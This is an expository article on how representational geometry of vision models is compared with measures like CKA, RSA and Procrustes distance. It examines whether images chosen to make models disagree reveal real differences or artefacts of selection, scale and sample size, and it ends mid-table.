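# Images Chosen to Make Vision Models Disagree: Real Differences in Representational Geometry or Artefacts of the Test

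## What representational geometry is and how a comparison can mislead

A vision model is a neural network that passes an image's pixels through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. One layer's output for a single image is a list of numbers, often several hundred or several thousand long, called the image's *embedding*. These numbers can be used as coordinates, so that each image is a point in a space with many dimensions and a set of images is a cloud of points.

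The *representational geometry* of a model is the pattern of distances or similarities among the points in that cloud, whatever axes the coordinates refer to. Psychologists used the idea before deep learning to study judgements of similarity, and neuroscientists later applied it to brain recordings. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat each neuron in a brain region as one dimension and each pattern of activity as one point, and infer from the distances which distinctions the region preserves and which it drops. The same inference works for a model. If photographs of dogs all fall in one tight cluster and photographs of cars in another far away, the layer separates dogs from cars and keeps little else. If the dogs also spread out in order of size, the layer has kept size as well. Two models can sort dogs from cars equally well and still differ in whether they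 keep size.

Comparisons of this kind are becoming more common. The organisers of the *Representational Alignment* workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, counted 688 papers on the subject among the submissions for 2026, up from 303 for 2024. Some researchers want to know whether networks with different designs have learned the same thing, and others want to know which network most resembles the human visual system. Both questions are hard to answer with ordinary photographs, because many models look much alike on them. One approach is to choose or create a set of images on which the models disagree, called a *divergent set*. Disagreement on such a set may reflect real differences between the models, but it may also come from how the images were chosen or how the score is calculated.

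### From embeddings to a single score

Suppose the set holds *n* images and the layer has *p* units. Stacking the embeddings gives a matrix *X* with one row per image and one column per unit. A second model gives a matrix *Y* whose rows represent the same images in the same order, but whose columns represent that model's own units, so the fifth column of *Y* has no particular connection to the fifth column of *X*. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with two networks that differ only in the order of their units. Subtracting one network's matrix from the other's gives a nonzero difference, even though the order of the units is arbitrary and the networks are the same for practical purposes.

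Two steps avoid this problem. The first is centring, which subtracts each column's average over the images from that column and so moves the middle of the cloud to the origin. The second is to multiply the centred matrix *X* by its own transpose, which gives the *Gram matrix*, *K* = *XX*ᵀ, a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. The entry for images *i* and *j* is the inner product of their centred embeddings (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up). It is large and positive when both embeddings are long and point the same way from the centre, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. The rows and columns both correspond to images rather than units, so a layer with 512 units and a layer with 2,048 units yield tables of the same size for the same images, and the two tables can be compared directly.

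*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, scores how well two such tables match. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a tool for comparing neural networks. Write *K* for the centred Gram matrix of the first model and *L* for that of the second. The linear version of the score is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^{2}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^{2}}}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

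where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In words, one multiplies matching entries of the two tables, adds up the products, and divides by the overall size of each table. CKA is thus the cosine between two tables, each treated as one long list. It equals 1 when one table is a constant multiple of the other. It equals 0 when no unit of the first model correlates with any unit of the second, which the right-hand form makes plain, since its numerator adds up the squared products of every pair of units.

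Kornblith and colleagues tested such scores by training ten copies of one convolutional network from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the layer that scored as most similar in another copy was the one at the same depth. It was 99.3 per cent of the time with CKA, 45.4 per cent with linear regression, and 15.1 per cent with the best of the scores built on canonical correlation, which had been the usual choice until then. This result largely explains CKA's popularity, although CKA has weaknesses, including sensitivity to outlying images and bias in small samples.

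*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives a second way to interpret the score. The paper assigns each image a random target value, then fits a linear readout to predict those values from each model's representations, with a penalty on large weights. Linear CKA is exactly the agreement between the two models' predictions, averaged over many random sets of targets and normalised. A high score therefore means that a simple readout can extract the same information about as easily from either model.

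An older method, *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), uses distances instead of inner products. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, set out to relate brain recordings to computer models without first matching neurons to units. The researcher records each system's response to *n* images, computes the dissimilarity of every pair of images to fill an *n*-by-*n* table, and then correlates the two systems' tables, usually by rank, so that only the order of the distances counts. The researcher also chooses the dissimilarity measure, and Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures, note that RSA's properties depend on this choice. Rotating a model's axes has no effect on the result with straight-line distance, but it can change the result with the popular correlation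 distance, which first removes each image's average activity across units.

*Procrustes distance* skips the tables and works on the clouds themselves. One centres both clouds, then rotates and if necessary reflects one of them until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the gap that remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F$$

Here *Q* ranges over all rotations and reflections. If the models have different numbers of units, the narrower matrix gets extra columns of zeros. This distance grows when all the numbers of one model double, so Williams and colleagues also define a version that first rescales each cloud to unit size. Procrustes is the stricter of the two measures. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the average readouts of the two models are close, but the converse does not hold in general.

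*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) gives an empirical reason to prefer CKA and Procrustes distance. Across 19 vision models, these two measures corresponded more closely to the models' similarity in classification behaviour than the other measures tested, including linear predictivity, which is popular in neuroscience.

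### Four photographs and a quarter turn

A small example shows what affects these scores. Suppose Model A embeds four photographs, of a dog by day, a dog by night, a car by day and a car by night. It has only two units, the first separating dogs from cars and the second, more weakly, day from night. The embeddings, in order, are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Each unit already averages zero across the photographs. The Gram matrix row for the dog by day is 5, 3, −3, −5, so that photograph is most similar to itself, then to the other dog, and least similar to the car by night.

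Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, which sends each point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*). Its embeddings are (−1, 2), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (1, −2). The two models have identical Gram matrices. The squared entries of each matrix add up to 272, as do the products of matching entries, so CKA is 272 / (√272 × √272) = 1. Comparing the models one photograph at a time makes them seem to have nothing in common, because the cosine between the two embeddings of each photograph is 0. For the dog by day, the inner product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0.

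Model C keeps the axes of model A but multiplies the value of the day-and-night unit by four, which gives (2, 4), (2, −4), (−2, 4) and (−2, −4). It makes only the same two distinctions as model A.

| Compared with model A | Model B (A turned by 90°) | Model C (one unit of A times four) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine for each photograph | 0 | 0.8 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.47 |
| RSA (straight-line distance, rank correlation) | 1 | 0.5 |
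| Procrustes distance at unit size | 0 | 0.63 |

Raw cosine rates model C as similar to model A and model B as dissimilar. All three geometric measures reverse that order. In model A, the two dogs are closer together than the dog and the car by day, but in model C they are twice as far apart as that pair, and no rotation can undo this change.

A score is *invariant* to a transformation that leaves it unchanged. Linear CKA is invariant to rotation and reflection, and therefore to any reordering of the units. It is also invariant to uniform rescaling, which multiplies every number in a model's representation by the same factor, and centring makes it invariant to a shift of the whole cloud of points. RSA with straight-line distances and rank correlation has the same invariances, as does Procrustes distance once both clouds are scaled to unit size. None of the three is invariant to rescaling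 the dimensions by different amounts.

Researchers have argued over what should count as the same model. The case for disregarding rotation is strong. Kornblith and colleagues point out that if a network's starting weights favour no direction, training is just as likely to produce the rotated solution as the unrotated one, so the axes carry no information. This argument applies only to hidden layers, because each column in the output layer stands for a particular category. Klabunde and colleagues observe that a score that ignores the order of the columns there would treat two models as equivalent even if they assigned full confidence to different categories.

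Unequal rescaling is harder to classify. Raghu and colleagues had earlier wanted a score that ignores it too, because the next layer of the network could always reverse it by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues replied that any score with this broader invariance gives the same value for all matrices of full rank once the layer has at least as many units as there are images, so it can no longer tell models apart. They also argued that the relative size of directions seems to be meaningful, since networks trained from different starting weights agree on which directions are large. The readout account of Harvey and colleagues also suggests that relative size matters. Reading day and night from model A takes larger weights than reading it from model C, so if large weights are penalised, the information is less accessible in A. The drop from 1 to 0.47 is therefore hard to classify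 without knowing what the comparison is for, but it is not evidence that one model can tell day from night and the other cannot.

Even networks that match perfectly on all three measures for one set of images can still differ in their internal wiring and in their behaviour on other images. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained two groups of 20 small networks on handwritten digits, with an added pressure in one group that pushed individual units to specialise in single digits. Average CKA was 0.976 for both groups, and neither RSA nor a Procrustes score showed a significant difference. Yet the specialised networks were slightly less accurate on heavily blurred digits, at 28 per cent against 32 per cent.

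### Why researchers look for images that divide models

Ordinary test images are poor at telling good models apart. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) point out in *Controversial stimuli* that if two classifiers both label nearly every test image correctly, they must agree on nearly every image. They may still rely on different features. For example, a network could learn to separate pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. On ordinary photographs, it would give much the same labels as a model that relies on the animals' appearance.

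In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with different starting weights, architectures and training tasks, and tested how well other networks' responses to the same natural photographs could predict each one. A small group of dimensions recurred across networks, but most were specific to the network they came from. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, a study of 162 models, also reports shared dimensions across architectures, training objectives and training data. CKA weights each direction by how much the embeddings vary along it, and the shared dimensions tend to have high variance. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA on photographs and still differ in many directions along which photographs hardly vary.

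Researchers still dispute how alike the models are. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they improve. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared each similarity score with the scores that remain after shuffling which image goes with which. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely vanished from global measures such as CKA, but agreement about which items are near neighbours survived, even between models of images and models of text. Models may therefore share the small-scale layout of the cloud but differ in its overall shape, and a search for divergent images could exploit that difference.

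There are two ways to obtain such images. *Selection* means searching an existing collection for the photographs that score highest on some measure of disagreement. *Synthesis* means starting from noise or a photograph and changing the pixels step by step to increase the disagreement. Golan and colleagues consider synthesis more flexible because it can produce images that no collection contains. They also see an advantage in the fact that these images can be far from anything in the training data, because a model's response to unfamiliar images reveals the assumptions it uses to generalise.

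In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) stress that a similarity score depends on the input as well as on the models, and that we can hardly expect models to agree on inputs far outside the training data. Their evidence comes from language, where models agree more about common words than about rare ones. If the same is true of images, some of the disagreement on strange synthetic pictures arises only because neither model has learned much about them. Selected photographs are less exposed to this problem, though a selection procedure may favour the oddest photographs in the collection.

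### Four ways to mistake the test for the models

A *coordinate artefact* is apparent disagreement that disappears when we rotate, reflect or reorder one model's axes. The cosine of 0 between models A and B is an example. A *scale artefact* is a change in a score caused by the size of some embeddings or dimensions, with no change in what the model distinguishes. A *composition effect* is a change in a score caused by the mix of images in the set, while each model stays the same. A *selection artefact* is disagreement that is large only because someone picked the images for it using the same models and measure.

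Coordinate artefacts are the easiest to rule out, since CKA is immune to them by construction. They mainly affect scores that compare a single image's embeddings across two models. Composition effects are subtler because they involve no calculation error. If we replace the day and night photographs in the example of models A and C with four taken in nearly the same light, the second coordinate becomes 0.25 or −0.25 in model A and 1 or −1 in model C. CKA between the two models then rises from 0.47 to 0.97, although neither model has changed. They still weigh lighting differently, but the choice of images determines how much that difference affects the score.

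Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured the effect by computing CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Scores were fairly steady for pairs that were very similar or very dissimilar on average, but varied considerably between datasets for pairs in the middle of the range. Relative similarities were more consistent across datasets for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, than for models trained on labels or captions. A drop in CKA between a general collection of images and a special one is therefore not unusual for many pairs of models.

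Even the number of images can affect a comparison. *Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* counts how many of an image's *k* closest neighbours two models have in common. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a finding by Koepke and colleagues that this overlap, measured between vision and language models, falls sharply on larger sets if *k* stays fixed but holds steady if *k* grows in proportion. A divergent set and its comparison set therefore need to be the same size for a difference in overlap to be meaningful.

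Selecting images by how much models disagree on them adds a problem that no choice of measure removes. Two models might differ a little on each of 100,000 photographs, partly by accident. If a researcher keeps the 100 with the largest differences and measures them again on the same two models, those 100 are bound to look divisive. Gröger and colleagues analyse the opposite case, in which researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match. Even for unrelated networks, the expected best score is above the average, and the gap can grow as researchers search more pairs. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by running the whole search on shuffled data, including the step that picks the best match. Searching many images for the worst match can similarly make two models look more different than they are.

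A real difference, then, must meet three conditions. First, it must remain after the transformations that the comparison permits, which for hidden layers are normally rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling. Second, it must reappear in *held-out models*, which were not used to choose the images. Chen and Bonner found that most dimensions were idiosyncratic even among 20 networks that shared their architecture, task and training data and differed only in their random starting weights, so a search run on one pair of networks can easily pick images that reflect quirks of that pair. If the claim is that models trained with labels differ from models trained without them, a new pair of the same two kinds should diverge on the same images. Third, the disagreement must exceed what the same models show on a *random baseline set*, which is drawn without regard to disagreement but matches the divergent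 set in size and kinds of images. If half of the divergent set consists of night scenes, half of the baseline should too.

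## Images to which models give different labels

*Label disagreement*, in which models assign different categories to the same image, is the easiest kind of divergence to measure because it requires only the models' final outputs. The idea of creating images to provoke such disagreement came from research on image quality. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, compared two formulas that predict how good a distorted photograph looks to people. Their program altered the photograph's pixels to maximize one formula's score, and then to minimize it, while holding the other's fixed. It then swapped the formulas and repeated this. People picked the better image in each resulting pair. If they could easily see a difference between two images that a formula scored as equal, the pair was evidence against that formula.

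Wang and Simoncelli compared mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between the pixels of the original and the distorted photograph, with a newer index of structural similarity. Five people judged 200 pairs of images. At medium and high levels of distortion, they found it much easier to tell two images apart when the images had equal mean squared error than when they had equal structural similarity, so the structural index did better. It had also done better on a database of 779 distorted photographs, but Wang and Simoncelli argued that no such database can cover more than a tiny part of the space of possible images.

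### How to synthesise a controversial image

Golan and colleagues extended this idea from a single quality score to a choice among categories. They call an image *controversial* if two models give clearly different responses to it. Suppose we want model A to see a 7 and model B to see a 3. The controversiality of an image *x* is then

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(7\mid x),\;1-p_A(3\mid x),\;p_B(3\mid x),\;1-p_B(7\mid x)\,\}$$

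where *p*ₐ(7 | *x*) is the probability, according to model A, that the image contains a 7, and the other terms work in the same way. The models judge each digit separately, so they can also report two digits or none. Taking the minimum means that the weakest of the four conditions sets the score. If A gives 0.9 to the 7 and 0.1 to the 3, while B gives 0.8 to the 3 and 0.3 to the 7, the four terms are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the score is 0.7. Golan and colleagues required at least 0.75.

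The synthesis starts from random noise. At each step, the program estimates how a small change to each pixel would affect a smoothed version of the score, then changes the pixels to raise that smoothed score. If the result is not controversial enough, the program starts again from new noise. Golan and colleagues prefer noise to photographs because any recognisable shape in the finished image must then come from the models.

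At least one of the two models must be wrong about such an image. If it shows only a 7, B is wrong, and if it shows only a 3, A is wrong. If it shows neither digit, both are wrong. Both are also wrong if it shows both digits, because each model classifies one of them as absent. Since this holds whatever the right answer is, no one has to label images during the synthesis. Golan and colleagues used human judges to determine which model was at fault.

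### Which models matched human judgements

The first experiment used nine models trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Most were *discriminative* networks, which learn only to map images to labels. Others were *generative* models, which learn what images of each digit look like and label a new image with the digit that best explains it. Some of the discriminative networks had undergone *adversarial training*, which means training on images altered slightly to fool the network. Golan and colleagues selected 20 controversial images for each of the 36 pairs of models, added 100 ordinary test digits, and asked 30 people to rate how likely each digit was to be present in each image.

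The second experiment used seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, horse and ship. It had 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. Golan and colleagues ran it twice, with newly synthesised images and 30 new people each time, and got nearly identical results.

Each model's score is the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over people. These are the scores of some of the models:

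| Model | Controversial images | Ordinary images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: generative (ABS) | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Digits: adversarially trained (Madry ℓ₂) | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Digits: plain discriminative (small VGG) | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Photographs: hybrid generative and discriminative (JEM-20) | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Photographs: adversarially trained (Engstrom ℓ∞) | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
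| Photographs: plain discriminative (VGG-16) | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

The generative model best predicted people's ratings of digits, and the hybrid model best predicted their ratings of photographs. Neither predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. Images to which two plain discriminative networks gave different labels usually looked like nothing recognisable to people, so both networks were wrong. When a discriminative network and the generative model gave different labels, people almost always saw the digit that matched the generative model's label.

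Golan and colleagues also tested other explanations for the generative model's success on digits. The model contains a separate network for each digit, but a discriminative model built the same way did no better than the ordinary discriminative version. Classifiers using features learned from natural photographs did not match the generative model, and its advantage persisted when the synthesis began from real digits instead of noise.

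The ranking still depends on the mix of images, so it is a composition effect as defined earlier. About 88 per cent of the images in each experiment were controversial. When Golan and colleagues simulated other proportions, the generative digit model beat the discriminative ones only if controversial images made up the vast majority. The hybrid model's lead on photographs held over most of the range of proportions. The digit result is therefore better evidence about how models treat unfamiliar images than about which model is most human-like in general.

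### What changes when a model is not the target

Each of the nine digit models was a target in 160 of the 720 controversial images. This made the comparison among the nine fair, but a tenth model would have had an advantage, because no image was designed to expose its weaknesses. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, measured how large that advantage can be. They used four adversarially trained classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They searched the outputs of an image generator so that the images would have object-like forms rather than meaningless patterns, and obtained 1,008 images. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each image, choosing between the two categories that the targeted models had reported.

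On images that targeted them, the four models agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. The average of the four was bound to be about 50 per cent, because the two targeted models give opposite answers and people have only two options, so every human choice matches exactly one of the models. The matches could still have been divided unevenly. If one model had agreed with people 86 per cent of the time, the other three would have averaged 38 per cent. Reznik and colleagues checked that their analysis could detect a model that agreed with people this often by simulating human choices from each model's predictions in turn. The model used to simulate the choices scored between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent. The real result therefore means that none of the four models was close to human judgement.

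On images made to divide the other models, the same four agreed with people between 64.6 and 72.0 per cent of the time. Another 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the images agreed with people between 60.7 and 73.2 per cent of the time. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86 per cent of the time. Much of the original disagreement was therefore specific to the models the images were made to divide, but a substantial gap remained between the held-out models and people.

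The held-out models also disagreed with one another, agreeing on only 67.2 per cent of choices on average. It is hard to take this as evidence that the models diverge, because the experiment had no baseline set of images generated without regard to disagreement. Models might agree just as rarely on any images that look this strange.

### Agreement among 1,355 models

Selecting existing photographs avoids some of this strangeness. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) adapted Wang and Simoncelli's competition to classifiers by searching a large unlabelled collection for images on which their predictions strongly disagreed. In *Let's disagree to agree* (2024), Cheung, Grant and colleagues searched on a much larger scale, using 1,355 vision models of many designs, sizes and training methods.

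With so many models, it is impractical to consider every pair separately. Cheung and colleagues instead gave each image a single agreement score, taken from a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among many raters. If *n* models label image *i*, and *T*ᵢⱼ of them choose category *j*, the score is

$$p_i=\frac{\sum_j T_{ij}^{2}-n}{n(n-1)}$$

The score is the share of all pairs of models that give the image the same label. If ten models all label it "dog", the sum of the squared label counts is 100, and the score is (100 − 10) / 90 = 1. If five label it "dog" and five "wolf", the sum is 25 + 25 = 50, and the score is (50 − 10) / 90 = 0.44. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because each group of five contains 10 matching pairs, which makes 20 of 45. The score is 0 only if all ten models give different labels.

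The formula ignores which models are on which side. A 5–5 split scores 0.44 whether it separates convolutional networks from transformers or divides the models at random. Scattered answers can also score lower than clean splits. With 1,355 models, two nearly equal groups score about 0.50, so any image with a clearly lower score must have received at least three different labels. The lowest-scoring images are therefore not necessarily the best for telling two families of models apart. Some may be blurred, cluttered or ambiguous.

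Cheung and colleagues took the 1,000 images with the lowest agreement from the ImageNet validation set, and another 1,000 from ObjectNet, a test collection designed to control for biases in ordinary image datasets. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared agreement on these images with agreement on the full collections. Agreement was lower on the selected images across the range of accuracy.

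Across all the models, this drop is guaranteed, because the same models were used to select the images and then tested on them. The results for separate accuracy groups are a little more informative, because weak models could disagree on an image that strong models label the same way. Some ObjectNet images divided the models at every level of accuracy. But models from every group were used to select the images, so this is still not a test on held-out models.

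A more recent study has the same limitation. In *Consensus vs. Controversy* (2026), Lee sorted ImageNet photographs by how strongly 12 models disagreed about them, and reported about 4.5 times as much disagreement on the controversial images as on the consensus images. A large ratio was to be expected, because Lee measured disagreement with the same 12 models used to sort the images. Lee also found that models agreed more within an architectural family than across families. This is better evidence that design affects labels, because it does not follow from the sorting in the same way.

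### Why different labels need not mean different geometry

These results about labels don't settle whether the models differ in representational geometry. A classifier's last step divides the embedding space into regions and assigns a category to each. Two models with the same arrangement of embeddings can label images differently because their boundaries differ, and models with different arrangements can still give the same labels.

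Model A from the earlier example places two photographs of dogs at 2 on its first coordinate and two photographs of cars at −2. We add a fifth photograph, of a toy dog on wheels, at (0.5, 0). Two classifiers use these embeddings, but one answers "dog" whenever the first coordinate is above 0, and the other only when it is above 1. They agree on the first four photographs, but the first classifier calls the toy a dog and the second calls it a car. Their embeddings have identical geometry, so CKA is 1 and Procrustes distance is 0.

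Models A and C are an example of the opposite case. Model C multiplies the day-and-night coordinate by four. If both models answer "dog" when the first coordinate is above 0, they give the same labels to all four original photographs, but the CKA between them is only 0.47.

Before synthesising the digit images, Golan and colleagues rescaled and shifted each model's raw outputs so that its confidence fitted the test data better. This changed the probabilities in the controversiality formula, and therefore the score of any given image, without changing the hidden embeddings or their geometry.

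If two classifiers shared a geometry and their boundaries differed only slightly, the images they label differently would lie close to both boundaries, where confidence is normally low. An image that both models label confidently but differently therefore suggests a larger difference between them, though that difference could still lie in how the last step maps embeddings to labels. To find out whether the embeddings themselves differ, researchers have to compare them across a whole set of images.

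### Squares that separate two families of models

Cheung and colleagues made such a comparison in a smaller experiment, which they presented as a proof of concept. Each unit in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small neighbourhood of the layer before, whereas a transformer's attention layer can combine information from all parts of the image at once. The two designs might therefore respond differently to objects that are far apart, so Cheung and colleagues created images of squares separated by random distances.

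They showed these images to 100 convolutional models and 100 attention models and calculated CKA for every pair of models, then did the same with ImageNet photographs. On the squares, the table of scores had two clear blocks, because models resembled others of their own kind more than models of the other kind. The photographs separated the two groups much less clearly.

This is stronger evidence of a real difference than the drop in label agreement. The blocks can't be a coordinate artefact, because the score is CKA. The images came from a hypothesis about how the layers work, which could have failed. They didn't come from a search for the images that gave these 200 models the lowest scores, which would always have returned some. Each block contains 100 models, so the blocks are unlikely to reflect the quirks of one or two networks.

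How large the difference looks depends on the choice of images, as it did with the day and night photographs. Pictures of squares vary in so few ways that any disagreement about spacing can dominate the Gram matrix. It also depends on the similarity measure. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) compared how well several measures separate families of vision models and found that stricter ones generally separated them better. For example, Procrustes alignment did better than linear predictivity, which allows a more flexible mapping from one model to the other.

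It is also uncertain whether distance was the cause. The squares differ from photographs in many other ways, including their plain surfaces, sharp edges and lack of familiar objects, and any of these could affect the two kinds of model differently. A third set of images, with similar squares that vary in position and brightness but stay the same distance apart, could help separate the explanations. If the two blocks were just as clear on that set, variation in distance could not have produced them.

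## How a few images, large values or small samples can move a similarity score

The comparison of convolutional and attention models on pictures of squares used CKA, which combines all pairs of images into one score but doesn't weight them equally. A few images with very large embeddings can outweigh all the rest. When there are few images and many units, the score can also be high for two models that have nothing in common. Both problems matter for divergent sets, which are often small and which researchers choose for their unusual scores.

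### One photograph that decides the score

Models D and E each have a single unit, and both are shown the four photographs of a dog and a car, by day and by night. D's unit gives 1 for a dog and −1 for a car, while E's gives 1 for day and −1 for night. In the usual order, the embeddings are 1, 1, −1, −1 in D and 1, −1, 1, −1 in E. The two models organise the photographs in unrelated ways, so CKA is 0.

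Suppose we add a photograph of a clear blue sky, which both models place at 10. CKA rises to 0.91, although D still doesn't represent the time of day and E still doesn't represent the difference between dogs and cars. After centring, the sky is at 8 in each model and the other photographs are at −1 or −3. The sky's inner product with itself is therefore 64, while the largest entry of the Gram matrix that doesn't involve the sky is 9. The sky's row and column contain 94 per cent of the matrix's sum of squared entries.

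A single image can also make similar models look different. If D places the sky at 0 and an otherwise identical copy places it at 10, CKA falls from 1 to 0.05, even though the two models agree perfectly about the other four photographs.

| Models compared | CKA, four photographs | CKA with the sky | RSA, four photographs | RSA with the sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E, sky at 10 in both | 0 | 0.91 | −0.5 | 0.71 |
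| D and its copy, sky at 10 in the copy only | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.11 |

RSA here ranks the distances, so the sky image's distances count only as the largest, however large they are. The image can still distort the RSA score because it is in four of the ten pairs.

A second way of writing CKA explains the effect. The first *principal component* of a cloud of points is the direction along which it varies most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. CKA is then

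$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

where *λ*ᵢ is the variance of the first model along its *i*th component, *u*ᵢ is the list of the images' positions along that component, scaled to length 1, and *μ*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are the same quantities for the second model. If one component holds nearly all the variance in each model, the sum shrinks to a single term, (*u*₁ · *v*₁)². One distant image is enough to create such a component.

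### Blue backgrounds in a deep network

A few images can strongly affect similarity scores in real networks. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used CKA to compare every layer of a network with every other layer. It found that in very wide or deep networks, long runs of consecutive layers scored as nearly identical, forming a solid block in the table of scores. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to a small number of images.

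Researchers trained ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and other small image collections, and measured where each image fell along a layer's first principal component. In layers inside a block, most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images also had unusually large embeddings, and they looked alike. They all had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture from different starting weights.

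When Nguyen and colleagues removed the most dominant 10 per cent of images, the block disappeared in all three runs they examined. In one run, removing 1 per cent was enough. They also filled whole images with the colour of the top-left pixel. Solid blue images produced larger activations than the originals in the network whose dominant images were blue, but solid white ones did not.

The large responses are therefore a real but narrow property of the network. Inside the blocks, two training runs had very different representations according to CKA, but much of that difference came from one run responding strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white. This reveals little about how either run arranges the remaining images. The networks also did not need the dominant component to classify well. When Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on any first component holding more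 than 20 per cent of a layer's variance, the blocks disappeared and accuracy did not fall.

### Moving a group of points without changing the classes

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far such changes can push the score. They take a set of embeddings, make a copy, and move some of the copy's points a distance *c* in one direction while leaving the others in place. As *c* grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

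$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^{2}}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^{2}}}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

Here *ρ* is the share of points that stay in place, the middle fraction is the squared length of those points' average divided by the average squared length of all the embeddings, and *d* is the estimated number of dimensions the cloud effectively occupies. Suppose one image moves away from 9,999 others. After centring, this is equivalent to the others all moving away from it, so *ρ* is 1/10,000. If the image began at a typical distance from the centre and the cloud effectively occupies 100 dimensions, the limit is about 0.001.

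The limit describes very large movements, but moderate ones can be enough in practice. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube further from the other. Every point kept the same neighbours within its cube, and the cubes remained separate, but CKA soon fell below 0.2. They then took a network's embeddings of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and moved one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly dropped to nearly 0, though a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Moving just one image also lowered the score sharply, but the image had to move much further.

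In these cases, CKA reflects a real change in geometry, because moving a cluster increases the distances between clusters relative to the distances within them. But the arrangement inside each cluster is the same, so a score near 0 doesn't mean that the models share no structure. Gaps between object categories can affect the score in the same way when an image set mixes categories.

Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to change the CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy was 85.9 per cent at the start, 85.5 per cent after they trained all the layers to score as similar, and 85.4 per cent after they trained them to score as different. They also made the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree, at 85.5 per cent accuracy. In the final hidden layer of the network whose layers now scored as similar, a group of images from a single class had moved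 far away from everything else. The training objective did not specify outliers, but the optimiser produced them because they were an effective way to change CKA.

Scores can also fall without any outliers. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two identical representations and adds strong random noise to one of them across many units. CKA is then at most roughly √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of dimensions in the original representation and *n* is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 images, that limit is about 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two representations can support exactly the same function while their linear CKA tends to 0.

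### Why small samples make unrelated models look alike

Outliers can raise or lower CKA, but having too few images raises the ordinary version. In a layer with many more units than images, random embeddings tend to be nearly orthogonal. The off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are then small compared with the diagonal entries, which are each embedding's dot product with itself. Any two such matrices look alike because both have large diagonals.

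Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the resulting score. For two layers of unrelated random numbers, with *p* and *q* units and *n* images, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p}{p+n+1}\cdot\frac{q}{q+n+1}}$$

For two layers with 2,048 units each, the formula gives these values:

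| Number of images | Expected CKA with no relation at all |
|---|---|
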